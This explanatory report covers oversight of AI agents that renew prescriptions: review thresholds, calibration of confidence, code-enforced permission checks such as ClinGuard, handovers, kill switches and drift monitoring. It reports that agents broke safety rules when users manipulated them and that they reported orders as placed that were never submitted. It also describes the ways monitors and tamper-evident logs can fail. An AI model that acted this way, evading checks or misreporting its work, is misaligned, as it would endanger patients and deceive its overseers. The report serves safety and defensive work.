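Suppose a review costs $10, a harmful error costs $20,000 and reviewers catch half the errors. A clinician should then review any action whose chance of a harmful error is above 10/(0.5 × 20,000), or 0.1%. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to 10/(0.1 × 20,000), or 0.5%.

The formula correctly compares two options, but it omits a third, in which the hospital blocks the action and has a clinician handle the request from the beginning. Without that option, the second result implies that a hospital with careless reviewers should let the agent release more prescriptions unreviewed. Suppose the third option costs $40 per case and clinicians make a harmful error in 0.05% of cases, which adds an expected $10. For a group of renewals in which the agent is wrong 0.3% of the time, the expected costs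 per case are as follows.

| Option | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without review | $60 | $60 |
| Review the agent's prescription | $40 | $64 |
| Block, and have a clinician start afresh | $50 | $50 |

Review is the cheapest option if the reviewers are good, but if they are poor it is the most expensive and blocking is the cheapest. Releasing the prescriptions unreviewed is never the best choice here, because poor reviewing doesn't make the agent's errors less frequent or less harmful. The hospital can also improve the review. If spending $15 on each review instead of $10 raised the catch rate from 10% to 50%, the expected cost would be $45, less than the cost of blocking. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to fix the review or withdraw the permission. Utah's draft law tries to rule out the most superficial reviews. According to Nonalgorithmic, it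 would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct action into a wrong one, and that they look in time. For a review after the fact, *H* should include only the harm that someone can still prevent.

The cost of harm is also partly a value judgement. With a catch rate of 50%, the escalation threshold is 0.4% if an error costs $5,000 and 0.025% if it costs $80,000. Zheng and colleagues penalised a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one, and gave equal credit for correct decisions to escalate or not. Under that scoring, an agent should escalate only when the chance that a case needs it exceeds 25%. They state that their ratio does not estimate clinical harm, and a hospital that used it for apixaban would escalate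 far too few cases. Whoever sets the threshold should write down the assumed costs so that others can dispute them.

The calculation also determines the share of cases that clinicians review. They should review every case above the threshold and a random sample of those below it. Without these reviews, the hospital would soon have no current evidence of how often the agent is wrong.

### Can the agent's own confidence supply the probability?

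The formula needs a value of *p* for each case, and an obvious source is the agent itself, since many language models will give a confidence score if asked. *Answer or Defer?* describes a breast screening arrangement in which a model handles mammograms when its confidence is high and passes the rest to radiologists.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If an agent is overconfident, risky cases fall below the threshold and nobody reviews them. For example, if it reports a 0.05% chance of error for a group of renewals when the true figure is 1%, the hospital expects to lose $10 per case but loses $200 on average. If the agent is underconfident, clinicians review many cases that don't need it.

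The prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted such a mechanism, and most would not permit autonomous prescribing without one. The information they wanted depended on why the agent was unsure. They preferred to see the competing options when the evidence favoured no single treatment, but leaned towards seeing no recommendation when the agent had too little experience of similar cases.

Current evidence suggests that language models cannot yet provide confidence scores precise enough for the 0.1% threshold in the example. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical examination questions each. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet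 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. It also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. An average gap of six percentage points is respectable on an examination, but it is sixty times the threshold. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better, but a test with 100 questions per specialty could not show whether they are precise enough.

An agent's confidence can also mislead when information is missing, which is when the agent most needs to stop. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 examination questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 83% accuracy and 81% average confidence. But when the researchers replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. In a separate test, warning the models that details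 might be missing barely changed their confidence.

The test is a little unfair because it removes the correct option but keeps the patient's details, so a model could reasonably conclude that it had enough information and pick the closest remaining answer. GPT-5's average confidence did fall to 69%, and only about a quarter of its wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence. If people had set a cut-off at 80%, it would have stopped most of the errors that the model did not stop itself. It would probably also have stopped many correct answers to the ordinary questions, where average confidence was 81%.

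Audits cited in *Answer or Defer?* found that models averaged 82% to 97% confidence when they gave wrong answers about brain scans. Zheng and colleagues used stated confidence alone to decide which cases to escalate, and did no better than the models' own choices. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises research in which poor calibration for under-represented conditions made abstention harmful for patients with those conditions, even though the average error looked small. It also cites a finding that clinicians who knew a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model, so a hospital cannot assume that clinicians will catch as many diagnoses in escalated cases as they normally would.

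A hospital can instead estimate *p* from checked cases. If pharmacists re-examine 2,000 apixaban renewals without seeing the agent's reasoning and find six that were wrong, the estimate is 0.3%, regardless of the confidence the agent reported. This estimate applies to a group, not to an individual patient, so the hospital still needs fixed triggers for escalation, such as bleeding or an overdue kidney test. Low confidence can be an additional trigger, but a case that meets any other trigger should be escalated however confident the agent is.

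### Writing the permissions down

Liu and Liu propose two documents to record and justify these decisions. The automation scope of practice records what the agent may do and under which conditions, much like the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do without a doctor. The autonomy safety case explains why the hospital believes the agent is safe enough to have that authority, using evidence from where it will work, and states the remaining risks.

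Pan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the later article, describe how a hospital could draw up an agent's scope of practice. The hospital would divide the workflow into small tasks and give each a provisional tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the result and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. It would then check whether severity, irreversibility, uncertainty or possible bias calls for stricter limits, and name who may act on the output and who must supervise. Tier 0 is for work that only physicians may do. Tier 1 covers assistance such as drafting notes. In tier 2, the system may suggest diagnoses or flag drug interactions, but a clinician must accept the result before anyone acts on it. In tier 3, the system may carry out routine steps within fixed rules, such as scheduling follow-up visits.

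Pan and colleagues' examples do not include prescription renewal. One committee might see it as a routine step under a protocol and put it in tier 3, while another might call it treatment selection and put it in tier 0. Pan and colleagues intend the examples to be adapted locally, so both committees could be following the method correctly, which makes their written reasons more important than the tier number.

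The safety case sets out those reasons. For apixaban, the claim might be that the agent can renew the drug without prior approval for patients under 75 who have had a kidney test in the past six months. The evidence would include the 2,000 re-examined renewals, tests of whether the agent recognises bleeding in patients' own words, and the reviewers' measured catch rate. One remaining risk would be that some patients don't report bleeding. The safety case would also list the conditions the argument depends on, such as a particular version of the model and a working connection to the laboratory. If one of these conditions fails, the hospital knows which permission is no longer justified.

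Little evidence supports either document yet. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of the burden and the effects on care, and Pan and colleagues warn that small hospitals may lack the staff to keep such records up to date. An outdated safety case could be worse than none if it reassures people about a model the developer has already replaced.

### Widening and narrowing permissions

Most proposals start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. Dinc and Ardic would expand an agent's boundaries gradually, through formal validation. The American Medical Association's framework for agents similarly requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

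The evidence should come from the same task, the same kinds of patient and the same version of the model. A thousand safe renewals of a cholesterol drug are little evidence that the agent can renew apixaban safely. Physicians' agreement with the agent is useful only if they were checking its work, so a hospital should measure how often they catch the agent's errors before it relies on their approvals. It should also re-examine cases that the agent did not escalate, because an absence of complaints is weak evidence that those cases were handled safely. The hospital should change one parameter at a time. If it adds ten drugs and halves the review rate in the same week, it may not be able to tell which change caused a later error.

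A hospital should not wait for this much proof before narrowing what an agent may do. Pan and colleagues would move a task to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or the case falls outside the conditions in which the hospital validated the system. When a condition fails, Liu and Liu say the hospital can withhold one action, downgrade the task so that a clinician must approve each case, or suspend the agent's actions. If a patient's kidney test is missing, the hospital need only withhold that patient's renewal. An unannounced change of model justifies downgrading every renewal until someone has repeated the tests, and a serious injury with no clear cause may justify suspension.

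Narrowing an agent's permissions needs less evidence than widening them because extra review can cost much less than the harm it prevents. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and someone suspects that its error rate has jumped to 1%. Sending every case to a reviewer for a month costs $10,000. If the suspicion is right and reviewers catch half the errors, this prevents $100,000 worth of harm. The extra review is therefore worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right, but odds like that are too low to justify widening the agent's permissions.

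Tightening an agent's safety parameters can also harm patients. A patient whose apixaban runs out while the request waits in a queue may have a stroke, so the hospital needs to know in advance who will take over the cases the agent no longer handles. With defibrillators, documented failures attracted more attention than the shocks that patients had avoided. A restriction imposed after one alarming case should take effect at once but remain temporary until someone has compared the error rates with and without it.

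Different people should therefore approve the two kinds of change. Any clinician or pharmacist on duty should be able to pause a task, just as Pan and colleagues would let clinicians trigger stricter checking of a case. A committee should decide on any widening. Pan and colleagues propose one that includes clinical leaders and specialists in informatics, safety, law and the relevant field of medicine. The developer should supply evidence but not vote, because it gains from wider use.

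Permissions can also expire. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents for cybersecurity record an end date for each grant of authority and the person accountable for it. In a hospital, an agent's permission to renew apixaban prescriptions might lapse after six months unless the committee examined new evidence and extended it.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would give a state 90 days to decide on a company's application to provide clinical services through AI. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional two-year licence based on its own sworn statement. The deadline protects applicants and patients from a regulator that never decides, but it also means that an overworked agency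 would give an AI system more authority by doing nothing. If the system's authority had an expiry date instead, the same inaction would return the decisions to clinicians.

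## How are safety parameters enforced while the agent works?

An expiry date on a permission protects patients only if something stops the agent from using the permission after that date. The developer can put this limit in the agent's instructions, or the hospital can put it in separate software that every order must pass through.

Suppose the agent may not renew apixaban if the patient's last kidney test is more than six months old. One way to enforce this rule is to put it in the language model's instructions, which the model reads alongside the chart and the patient's messages. The model will usually follow the rule, but it may misread a date, overlook the rule in a long exchange or give in to a patient who insists that the test was fine. Another way is to let the model only propose prescriptions, not send them. An ordinary program then looks up the date of the test and sends the order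 to the pharmacy only if the test is recent enough. The model cannot change that program, so a patient who persuades the model still cannot get the renewal without a recent test.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 300 tasks in a simulated medical records system, always with the full safety policy in its instructions. The model broke at least one rule in 39% of tasks when it wrote its own requests to the records system, and in 23% when it used eight purpose-built tools. The researchers then put 23 of the rules into code around those tools. The code rejected any request that broke one of these rules, so the figure necessarily fell to zero. When simulated users tried to manipulate the model, it broke a rule in 62% of tasks without the code and in none with it.

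The agent completed more of the ordinary tasks with the code (67%) than with the same tools alone (59%), possibly because each rejection explained what was wrong and the model could try again. Newer models probably break fewer rules. In an airline test from the same study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. But a hospital that relies on instructions must still accept some violations of rules that a few lines of code could enforce.

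The zero violations apply only to those 23 rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) converted the whole 88-rule policy into code and found that agents working under the 23 rules still violated other parts of the policy in 56% of ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues had left out ten enforceable rules because writing them required medical knowledge they lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. A hospital would need its pharmacists to supply that knowledge.

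### One order through the checks

Suppose an agent proposes a 30-day renewal of apixaban for a 71-year-old woman. The checking software might handle the order as follows.

| Step | What the software checks | If the check fails | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission | The order is for the patient who asked, and the agent's permission covers apixaban and is still in force | Refuse | Agent, patient, permission and expiry date |
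| Data completeness | A kidney test from the past six months is on file, and the allergy and current-drug fields are not blank | Hold for a clinician | Each item, its date and where it came from |
| Clinical rules | The dose matches the last one a clinician prescribed, the patient takes no listed interacting drug, and she has not reached the cap on renewals | Hold or refuse, depending on the rule | Each rule, its version and its result |
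| Release | The order has passed every check | – | Time sent and the pharmacy's acknowledgement |

The permission check can use access controls that many hospitals already have. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), SMART on FHIR, a standard for connecting apps to health records, lets a hospital limit an agent to certain types of record, for certain patients, during a set period. An agent with permission only to read test results cannot alter the medication list, even if it misunderstands its task.

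For the data check, the software should read the chart itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied a rule-based checker to 1,260 runs of two freely available models on simulated record tasks and found that a quarter of the runs broke at least one rule. The most common problems included skipped laboratory checks and orders that the agent reported as placed but never submitted. The software should read the chart just before release, because the agent may be working from a copy that is hours old.

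Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. If an agent orders a drug, the pharmacy's acknowledgement is lost and the agent orders again, each order is within the dose limit but the patient receives two supplies. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for agents in general, checks each proposed action against the current state of the records and against earlier actions. It comes with a mathematical proof that any action it allows complies with the written policy, but the proof doesn't establish that the policy is right for patients.

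A hold or a refusal also needs someone to deal with it. In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar layer of checks for osteoporosis care and require each check to have a defined trigger, response, owner and log entry. Without an owner, a held order could sit in a queue over a weekend even if the software works as designed.

### ClinGuard

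*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detailed clinical version of this design as a proof of concept. The researchers, most of them at Duke University, have run the system on stored and synthetic patient records but never in live care, and three of them have applied for a patent on it.

ClinGuard separates the agent that drafts an action from the software that judges it, which Wu and colleagues call the sentinel. The agent receives only the patient data it needs and has no power to carry anything out. The sentinel judges each proposal against a frozen snapshot of the record, so that nobody has to guess later what the system knew at the time. The proposal must pass five gates in order:

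1. The agent is acting within its scope, its permissions and the privacy rules.
2. Every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. The hospital's rules allow this step, and its prerequisites are in place.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. The action has a risk level, a named person responsible and any signature it requires.

The sentinel stops at the first gate that the proposal fails, and either returns the proposal to the agent for revision or vetoes it and passes the case to a person. If the proposal passes all five gates, software with minimal permissions carries it out, although Wu and colleagues have specified but not built the part that would write to a commercial records system. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, so ClinGuard would probably hold the apixaban renewal even if the renewal passed every other check. Wu and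 colleagues allow the agent to act independently only on low-risk administrative work.

Fixed rules need precise definitions, and clinical language is often vague. One of ClinGuard's example rules counts a patient as haemodynamically unstable, meaning that their circulation is failing, if mean arterial pressure has stayed below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is receiving a drug to raise blood pressure, or if blood lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. If the pressure and drug data are both missing, ClinGuard treats the answer as "unknown" and sends the case to the attending physician. When the answer appears only in free text, a separate tool can suggest one, but ClinGuard treats any suggestion with less than 90% confidence as unknown. That cut-off is a cautious starting value that nobody has yet calibrated on a hospital's own data.

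Before a rule can block anything, the people who wrote it must test it on cases it should stop, cases it should let through and cases it cannot decide. Whenever someone changes a rule, ClinGuard reruns it on stored cases, and a named person must approve any action the change would newly allow.

In the worked example in *ClinGuard*, a doctor orders a patient's discharge to a nursing facility, and the agent drafts a referral. The list of medicines passes its check, but the referral lacks a screening form that some patients need before admission. The sentinel blocks the referral, tells the agent to attach the form and drafts a task for staff to complete it. The log records the rule that failed, its version, the sources consulted and two facilities the agent considered. One was close to the patient's family, but nobody had verified that it could provide the care, and the other was outside the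 insurer's network.

Each log entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The mismatch reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and a person with full access could replace both the log and the software that verifies it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party and to give its oversight staff a read-only copy of the log.

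In tests on real hospital records, ClinGuard's gates and other checks typically took about a tenth of a second, while the whole process took about 25 seconds, mostly waiting for the language model. ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals. It may have been right to stop them all, because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information, but the test doesn't show whether ClinGuard would approve a sound proposal.

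Wu and colleagues also planted errors in proposals. They counted an error as caught only if the relevant check flagged the altered proposal but not the original, so a system that rejected everything would have scored zero. ClinGuard caught at least 99% of four types of error: invented policy numbers, skipped steps, outdated snapshots and unfinished work reported as complete. It caught only 37% of missing prerequisites in the real records and 56.5% in the synthetic ones, mainly because the original proposals often lacked the same document, so the check flagged both versions. The researchers derived the errors from the checks themselves, so the results show that the checks work as written, but agents may make different mistakes in practice.

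A planned trial at Duke would introduce ClinGuard in one group of hospital units after another, in random order. ClinGuard would first run without affecting care. Later, a person would approve every action that leaves the unit, so the trial would not test ClinGuard with an agent acting alone.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of treatment

ClinGuard does not authorise a change if it cannot confirm the version of a rule, reach the checking software or write to its log. This would delay a nursing facility referral, but it can harm a patient whose treatment needs frequent adjustment, so staff need a way to override the block. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* gives the example of an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care that requires an electronic order. A nurse realises that the patient will probably need insulin and gets a verbal order from the doctor.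 The system allows a manual override and reminds the doctor to enter the order later.

Switching the agent off altogether can be dangerous, because the safe state depends on what else is happening to the patient. Suppose the agent is giving a patient 4 units of insulin an hour while liquid food runs continuously through a feeding tube. At 2 a.m. the glucose sensor starts producing erratic readings, so someone has to take over from the agent. If switching it off also stops the pump, the patient's blood sugar will climb because the food is still running. If the pump continues at 4 units and someone pauses the food for a scan, blood sugar may fall low enough to cause a seizure.

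The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* asks hospitals to settle such questions in advance. A soft limit, like those on drug pumps, can warn that a handover is coming. The hospital also has to decide what the agent does while a clinician is taking over. It can keep adjusting the treatment, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe. If a sensor is erratic, continuing to adjust is the worst choice. Returning to the rate from before the readings went wrong is probably best, provided the food is still running at the same speed.

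The guidance also calls for a limit on how long this transfer may last but lets the hospital set it. For the insulin patient, the limit should depend on how quickly blood sugar could become dangerous. If that might take 30 minutes, an unanswered alarm has to reach a second nurse well before then. Once a clinician has control, the agent can switch off or stay in "hot standby", where it keeps running so that it can take over again later. Standby would let the nurse compare the agent's suggested doses with the ones given.

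A nurse who has not been adjusting the insulin may know little about the patient's recent condition. In York's example, the pump sounds an alarm for the nurse to take over when it detects that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar. The nurse can see the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and a forecast. In the 2 a.m. case, the forecast would be based on bad readings, so the display should mark it as unreliable. The nurse also needs to know the last laboratory result and whether the pump is still delivering insulin. The pump may not detect that its sensor has failed, which is a reason to have another device monitor it. York's guidance allows either the pump or a separate device to do the monitoring.

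Restarting the agent needs conditions too. The hospital might require a new sensor, a named clinician's agreement and two readings that match the laboratory's. Someone must also enter any insulin the nurse gave by hand, because otherwise the agent might treat the same high reading twice.

York recommends rehearsing handovers in simulation and on the ward. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes that each hospital specify who may pause and resume an agent and what staff do while it is paused, and that it test these arrangements regularly. A rehearsal may show that the pause does not reach every part of the system, or that the backup plan depends on someone who doesn't work nights. ClinGuard's kill switch took about a tenth of a millisecond in bench tests, but finding a nurse to take over will take far longer. Stopping an agent also doesn't recall orders it has already sent. If a hospital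 suspends a prescribing agent over a suspected fault, somebody has to find its recent renewals and call the pharmacies.

### Orders that pass every rule and are still wrong

Suppose the 71-year-old woman fell last night and hit her head. Her daughter told the receptionist, who typed it into a telephone note. The kidney test is recent, the dose is unchanged and she takes no interacting drug, so the renewal passes every check. But the drug makes bleeding worse, so a clinician should examine her before anyone renews it.

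Fixed rules can protect against some errors much better than others. In Ghafouri's experiment, a rule-based checker caught 71% of 416 errors planted in correct sequences of actions. It caught all 60 actions on the wrong patient, all 18 tenfold dose errors and all 38 skipped laboratory checks, but only 30% of errors in units and none of the 60 orders that used a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral. Ghafouri had selected only sequences that already passed the checker, so the experiment cannot show how often the checker would stop a correct order.

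Hospitals can rewrite some vague rules so that software can enforce them. Hong and colleagues examined 57 relevant medical-record rules, and code probably could not enforce 23 of them because they required judgement or concerned matters such as tone and invented facts. "Escalate if the patient reports bleeding" is a rule of this kind. A hospital could replace it with a fixed yes-or-no question, like those proposed in Utah, but a question about bleeding would not have stopped the renewal for the woman who fell unless the hospital had also asked about falls.

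Supporters of fixed rules reply that rules are only one layer of protection. Hong and colleagues recommend using code wherever it can enforce a rule and less certain methods for the rest, and Xu, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot make an untested model safe. Ghafouri's results support combining different methods. A majority vote of six AI judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and the judges and the checker together caught 97%. Adding more judges helped much less, because they tended to miss the same errors. Even different methods can share a weakness if they use the same data. If neither the checker nor the judges receive the telephone note, the woman's fall will go unnoticed unless someone calls her.

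## How do overseers find out that an agent has become less safe?

If nobody calls the woman who fell, her renewal will look like all the others in the log. Overseers must find such errors among thousands of sound renewals and notice if the errors become more common. An agent that passed its tests can still get worse as patients, practice, data or the model change, which is called drift.

### Causes of drift

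An agent can become less safe when its patients change. Suppose a hospital tests a renewal agent in its outpatient clinics and then takes over the care of three nursing homes. The new patients have weaker kidneys and take more drugs, so the agent handles more difficult cases even though it hasn't changed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in the records of seven Toronto hospitals. A model for predicting deaths worked at community hospitals after training at academic ones, but when it was trained at community hospitals and used at academic ones, it became less accurate for patients aged 65 or older.

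An agent's behaviour can be correct under one guideline and wrong under the next. If specialists lower the recommended dose of apixaban for some patients, an agent that renews last year's dose for them still follows its rules but gives outdated treatment. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists new guidelines as a cause of drift, along with changes in how common a disease is and new laboratory hardware.

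Changes to the record system can affect every patient on the same day. A laboratory might start reporting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in different units, so that a normal value of 1 becomes 88. A software upgrade might move the allergy field, so that the agent finds it blank. The staff who make these changes may not know that an agent depends on the old format.

The developer can also update the model. The new version might treat bruising as trivial where the old one asked a follow-up question.

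It is hard to guess which changes will matter. When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered BNP, a blood test for heart strain, made the model much worse at predicting deaths among patients with diseases of the nervous system.

### Measured declines after launch

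In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiologists' societies warn buyers that a fixed model's performance will decline as equipment, software and patients change.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) measured such declines in four systems that one large healthcare organisation used in routine care for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. Each score in the table is the chance that a system ranks a patient who will have the outcome above one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

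| What the system predicts | Score before launch | Score from the seventh month | Time until the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 3–14 days |
| A specialist diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 2–8 weeks |
| An adverse outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 7–30 days |

Calibration usually worsened before ranking did. In the first six months, the sepsis system's ranking score fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its predicted risks had already stopped matching the actual ones. A system can therefore rank patients nearly correctly while its fixed alert threshold selects too many or too few of them. An agent that escalates above a fixed risk would have the same problem.

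Missing and delayed data had the strongest links to worsening calibration, while changes in patients' age and other demographics had little association with it. The missing data included recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the system made its prediction. These associations come from a single organisation, and other researchers cannot check them because Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous. The systems are also risk predictors rather than agents. Utah's pilot is eleven months old, so it cannot yet provide a comparable record for prescribing.

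Many hospitals say they look for such declines. In a 2024 survey, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% did not know. About half of the invited hospitals responded, and a hospital could answer yes if it had checked a model just once after launch. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found few recent reports of monitoring systems in actual operation.

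Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients. The 2024 monitoring figures cover only predictive models, so they may be a poor guide to how closely hospitals monitor generative AI.

### Early signals and late outcomes

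The best evidence of safety is what happens to patients, but it arrives late and is often incomplete, because a harmed patient may go to an unconnected hospital. People can report only the harm they recognise, whatever the law requires. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* adds that incident reporting suits single events, whereas AI performance may decline gradually, without any single incident to report.

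Even complete outcome data can mislead, because treatment changes the outcome. If an agent escalates a patient with early signs of bleeding and a doctor prevents a haemorrhage, the escalation may look unnecessary in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that this bias worsens as a model gets better at preventing harm. A hospital could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest, but the patients without it might lose a benefit that has become standard care.

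Overseers therefore also need signals that appear within days.

| Signal | What a change could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | A fall after an update could mean that the agent no longer recognises bleeding | This month's patients may be healthier |
| Overrides by clinicians or pharmacists | A rise could mean that they are finding more errors | A fall could mean that they have stopped checking |
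| Missing data | A rise in blank allergy fields could mean that the record system has changed | The agent may be handling the blanks correctly |

These signals are useful partly because the events they track are common. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 apixaban requests a month and normally escalates 120 of them. The monthly figure will usually vary by chance between about 100 and 140, so a fall to 70 needs an explanation at once. Serious errors are so rare that their number could double and overseers couldn't tell the increase from chance.

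Overrides may be the weakest of the three. In the two systems for which Kopanitsa had the data, worsening calibration was not clearly linked to how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts.

Software can also look for shifts in the agent's behaviour without knowing how patients fared. In a simulation on old records, Subasri and colleagues compared their model's predictions over a moving 14-day window with its earlier predictions. The method detected no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Retraining the model when the method detected a shift improved its performance. A shift in predictions shows only that something has changed, so clinicians still have to check cases to find out whether the change is harmful.

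*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends that health systems decide in advance which two or three conditions will automatically prompt a review and who will respond. For the renewal agent, one condition might be an escalation rate that stays outside its usual range for two weeks, and the response might be to require prior approval until someone finds the reason.

### What a clean sample proves

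Serious errors are rare, so a random sample without any proves less than it seems to.

If the true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible, called the 95% upper bound. For small rates, it is very close to 3/*n*. After 300 cases with no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If Utah's physicians found no errors in their first 250 checks of a medicine group, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

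Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.2% of them, or 20. Clinicians who review a random 5%, or 500 cases, should expect to find about one error. In 37% of months (0.998<sup>500</sup>), they would find none, even though about 20 patients had received a seriously wrong renewal. Finding no errors in 500 cases is also compatible with an error rate of 0.6%, or 60 errors a month.

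Doubling the sample to 1,000 cases would reduce the chance of seeing no errors to 14% but also double the cost. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, the chance that they report none in the original sample rises to 61%.

### Reviewing the riskier cases more often

The hospital can find more errors with the same 500 reviews if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose earlier reviews suggest that 15 of the 20 errors occur among the 1,000 patients who recently left hospital or whose records contain contradictions. The hospital could review 400 of these patients and 100 of the other 9,000.

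Reviewers should then expect to find about six errors instead of one, and the chance of finding none falls below 1%. To estimate the total number of errors, the hospital must correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers checked two-fifths of the riskier group, so each error they found there counts as 2.5. Each error among the other patients counts as 90, because reviewers checked only one in 90 of them.

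This method works badly if the hospital is wrong about where the errors are. Suppose an update causes all 20 errors to fall among the 9,000 patients who seemed low-risk. Reviewers would then have an 80% chance of missing every one, compared with 37% for the ordinary random sample. The hospital should therefore keep reviewing a reasonably large random sample of the low-risk cases, especially after a change to the model.

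### The cumulative sum chart

Monthly totals also leave out useful information. Two errors in the last week of May and two in the first week of June may be a warning, but each month's total looks ordinary. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines the evidence across months by updating a running score after every review. The chart could work as follows for the random sample of 500 cases a month.

1. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate, here 0.2%, and a rate it wants to detect quickly, here 0.8%.
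2. It gives each result a number of points, based on how much more likely that result is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one. An error is four times as likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.008/0.002), or 1.386. A clean case is slightly less likely, so it subtracts ln(0.998/0.992), or 0.00603. Dividing both by 0.00603 gives simpler numbers: an error adds 230 points and a clean case subtracts one.
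3. The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Otherwise, a long good period would build up credit that could hide a later decline.
4. When the score reaches a limit, here 600, the chart raises an alarm.

| Reviewed cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | All clean | 0 |
| 301 | Error | 230 |
| 302–451 | All clean | 80 |
| 452 | Error | 310 |
| 453–492 | All clean | 270 |
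| 493 | Error | 500 |
| 494–553 | All clean | 440 |
| 554 | Error | 670: alarm |

The first month (cases 1 to 500) had three errors and the second had only one so far, so a rule that required four errors in a calendar month would not have triggered.

A lower limit would detect a rise in errors sooner but cause more false alarms. With these settings, an agent whose error rate stayed at 0.2% would cause a false alarm about once every 33 months on average. If the rate rose to 0.8%, the alarm would come after about 620 reviews on average, or a little over five weeks.

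Hospitals have used these charts to monitor people for years. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* updated a chart after every operation instead of assessing each surgeon once a year. For one surgeon's operating times, a conventional CUSUM chart raised no alarm, while a differently designed one raised four, so alarms depend on the chart's design as well as the data. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, designed a chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would be in poor condition five minutes after birth. They monitored first-time mothers separately from other mothers. A hospital that samples riskier renewals more heavily should likewise chart them separately from other renewals, because the acceptable error rates differ.

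An alarm shows that the error rate has probably risen, but not why. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the hospital then work with the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to find the cause. If the errors began on the day of a software upgrade, the team can check the upgrade first.

### Testing again after an update

Updating a model makes much of the earlier evidence about its safety obsolete. If clinicians have found no errors in 1,500 renewals by the old model, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.2% on that model's error rate, but no bound for its replacement. Smaller changes can also make evidence obsolete. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* advises laboratories to lock and record each version of a model, and to reassess performance whenever someone retrains the model, moves a threshold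 or changes how data enter it.

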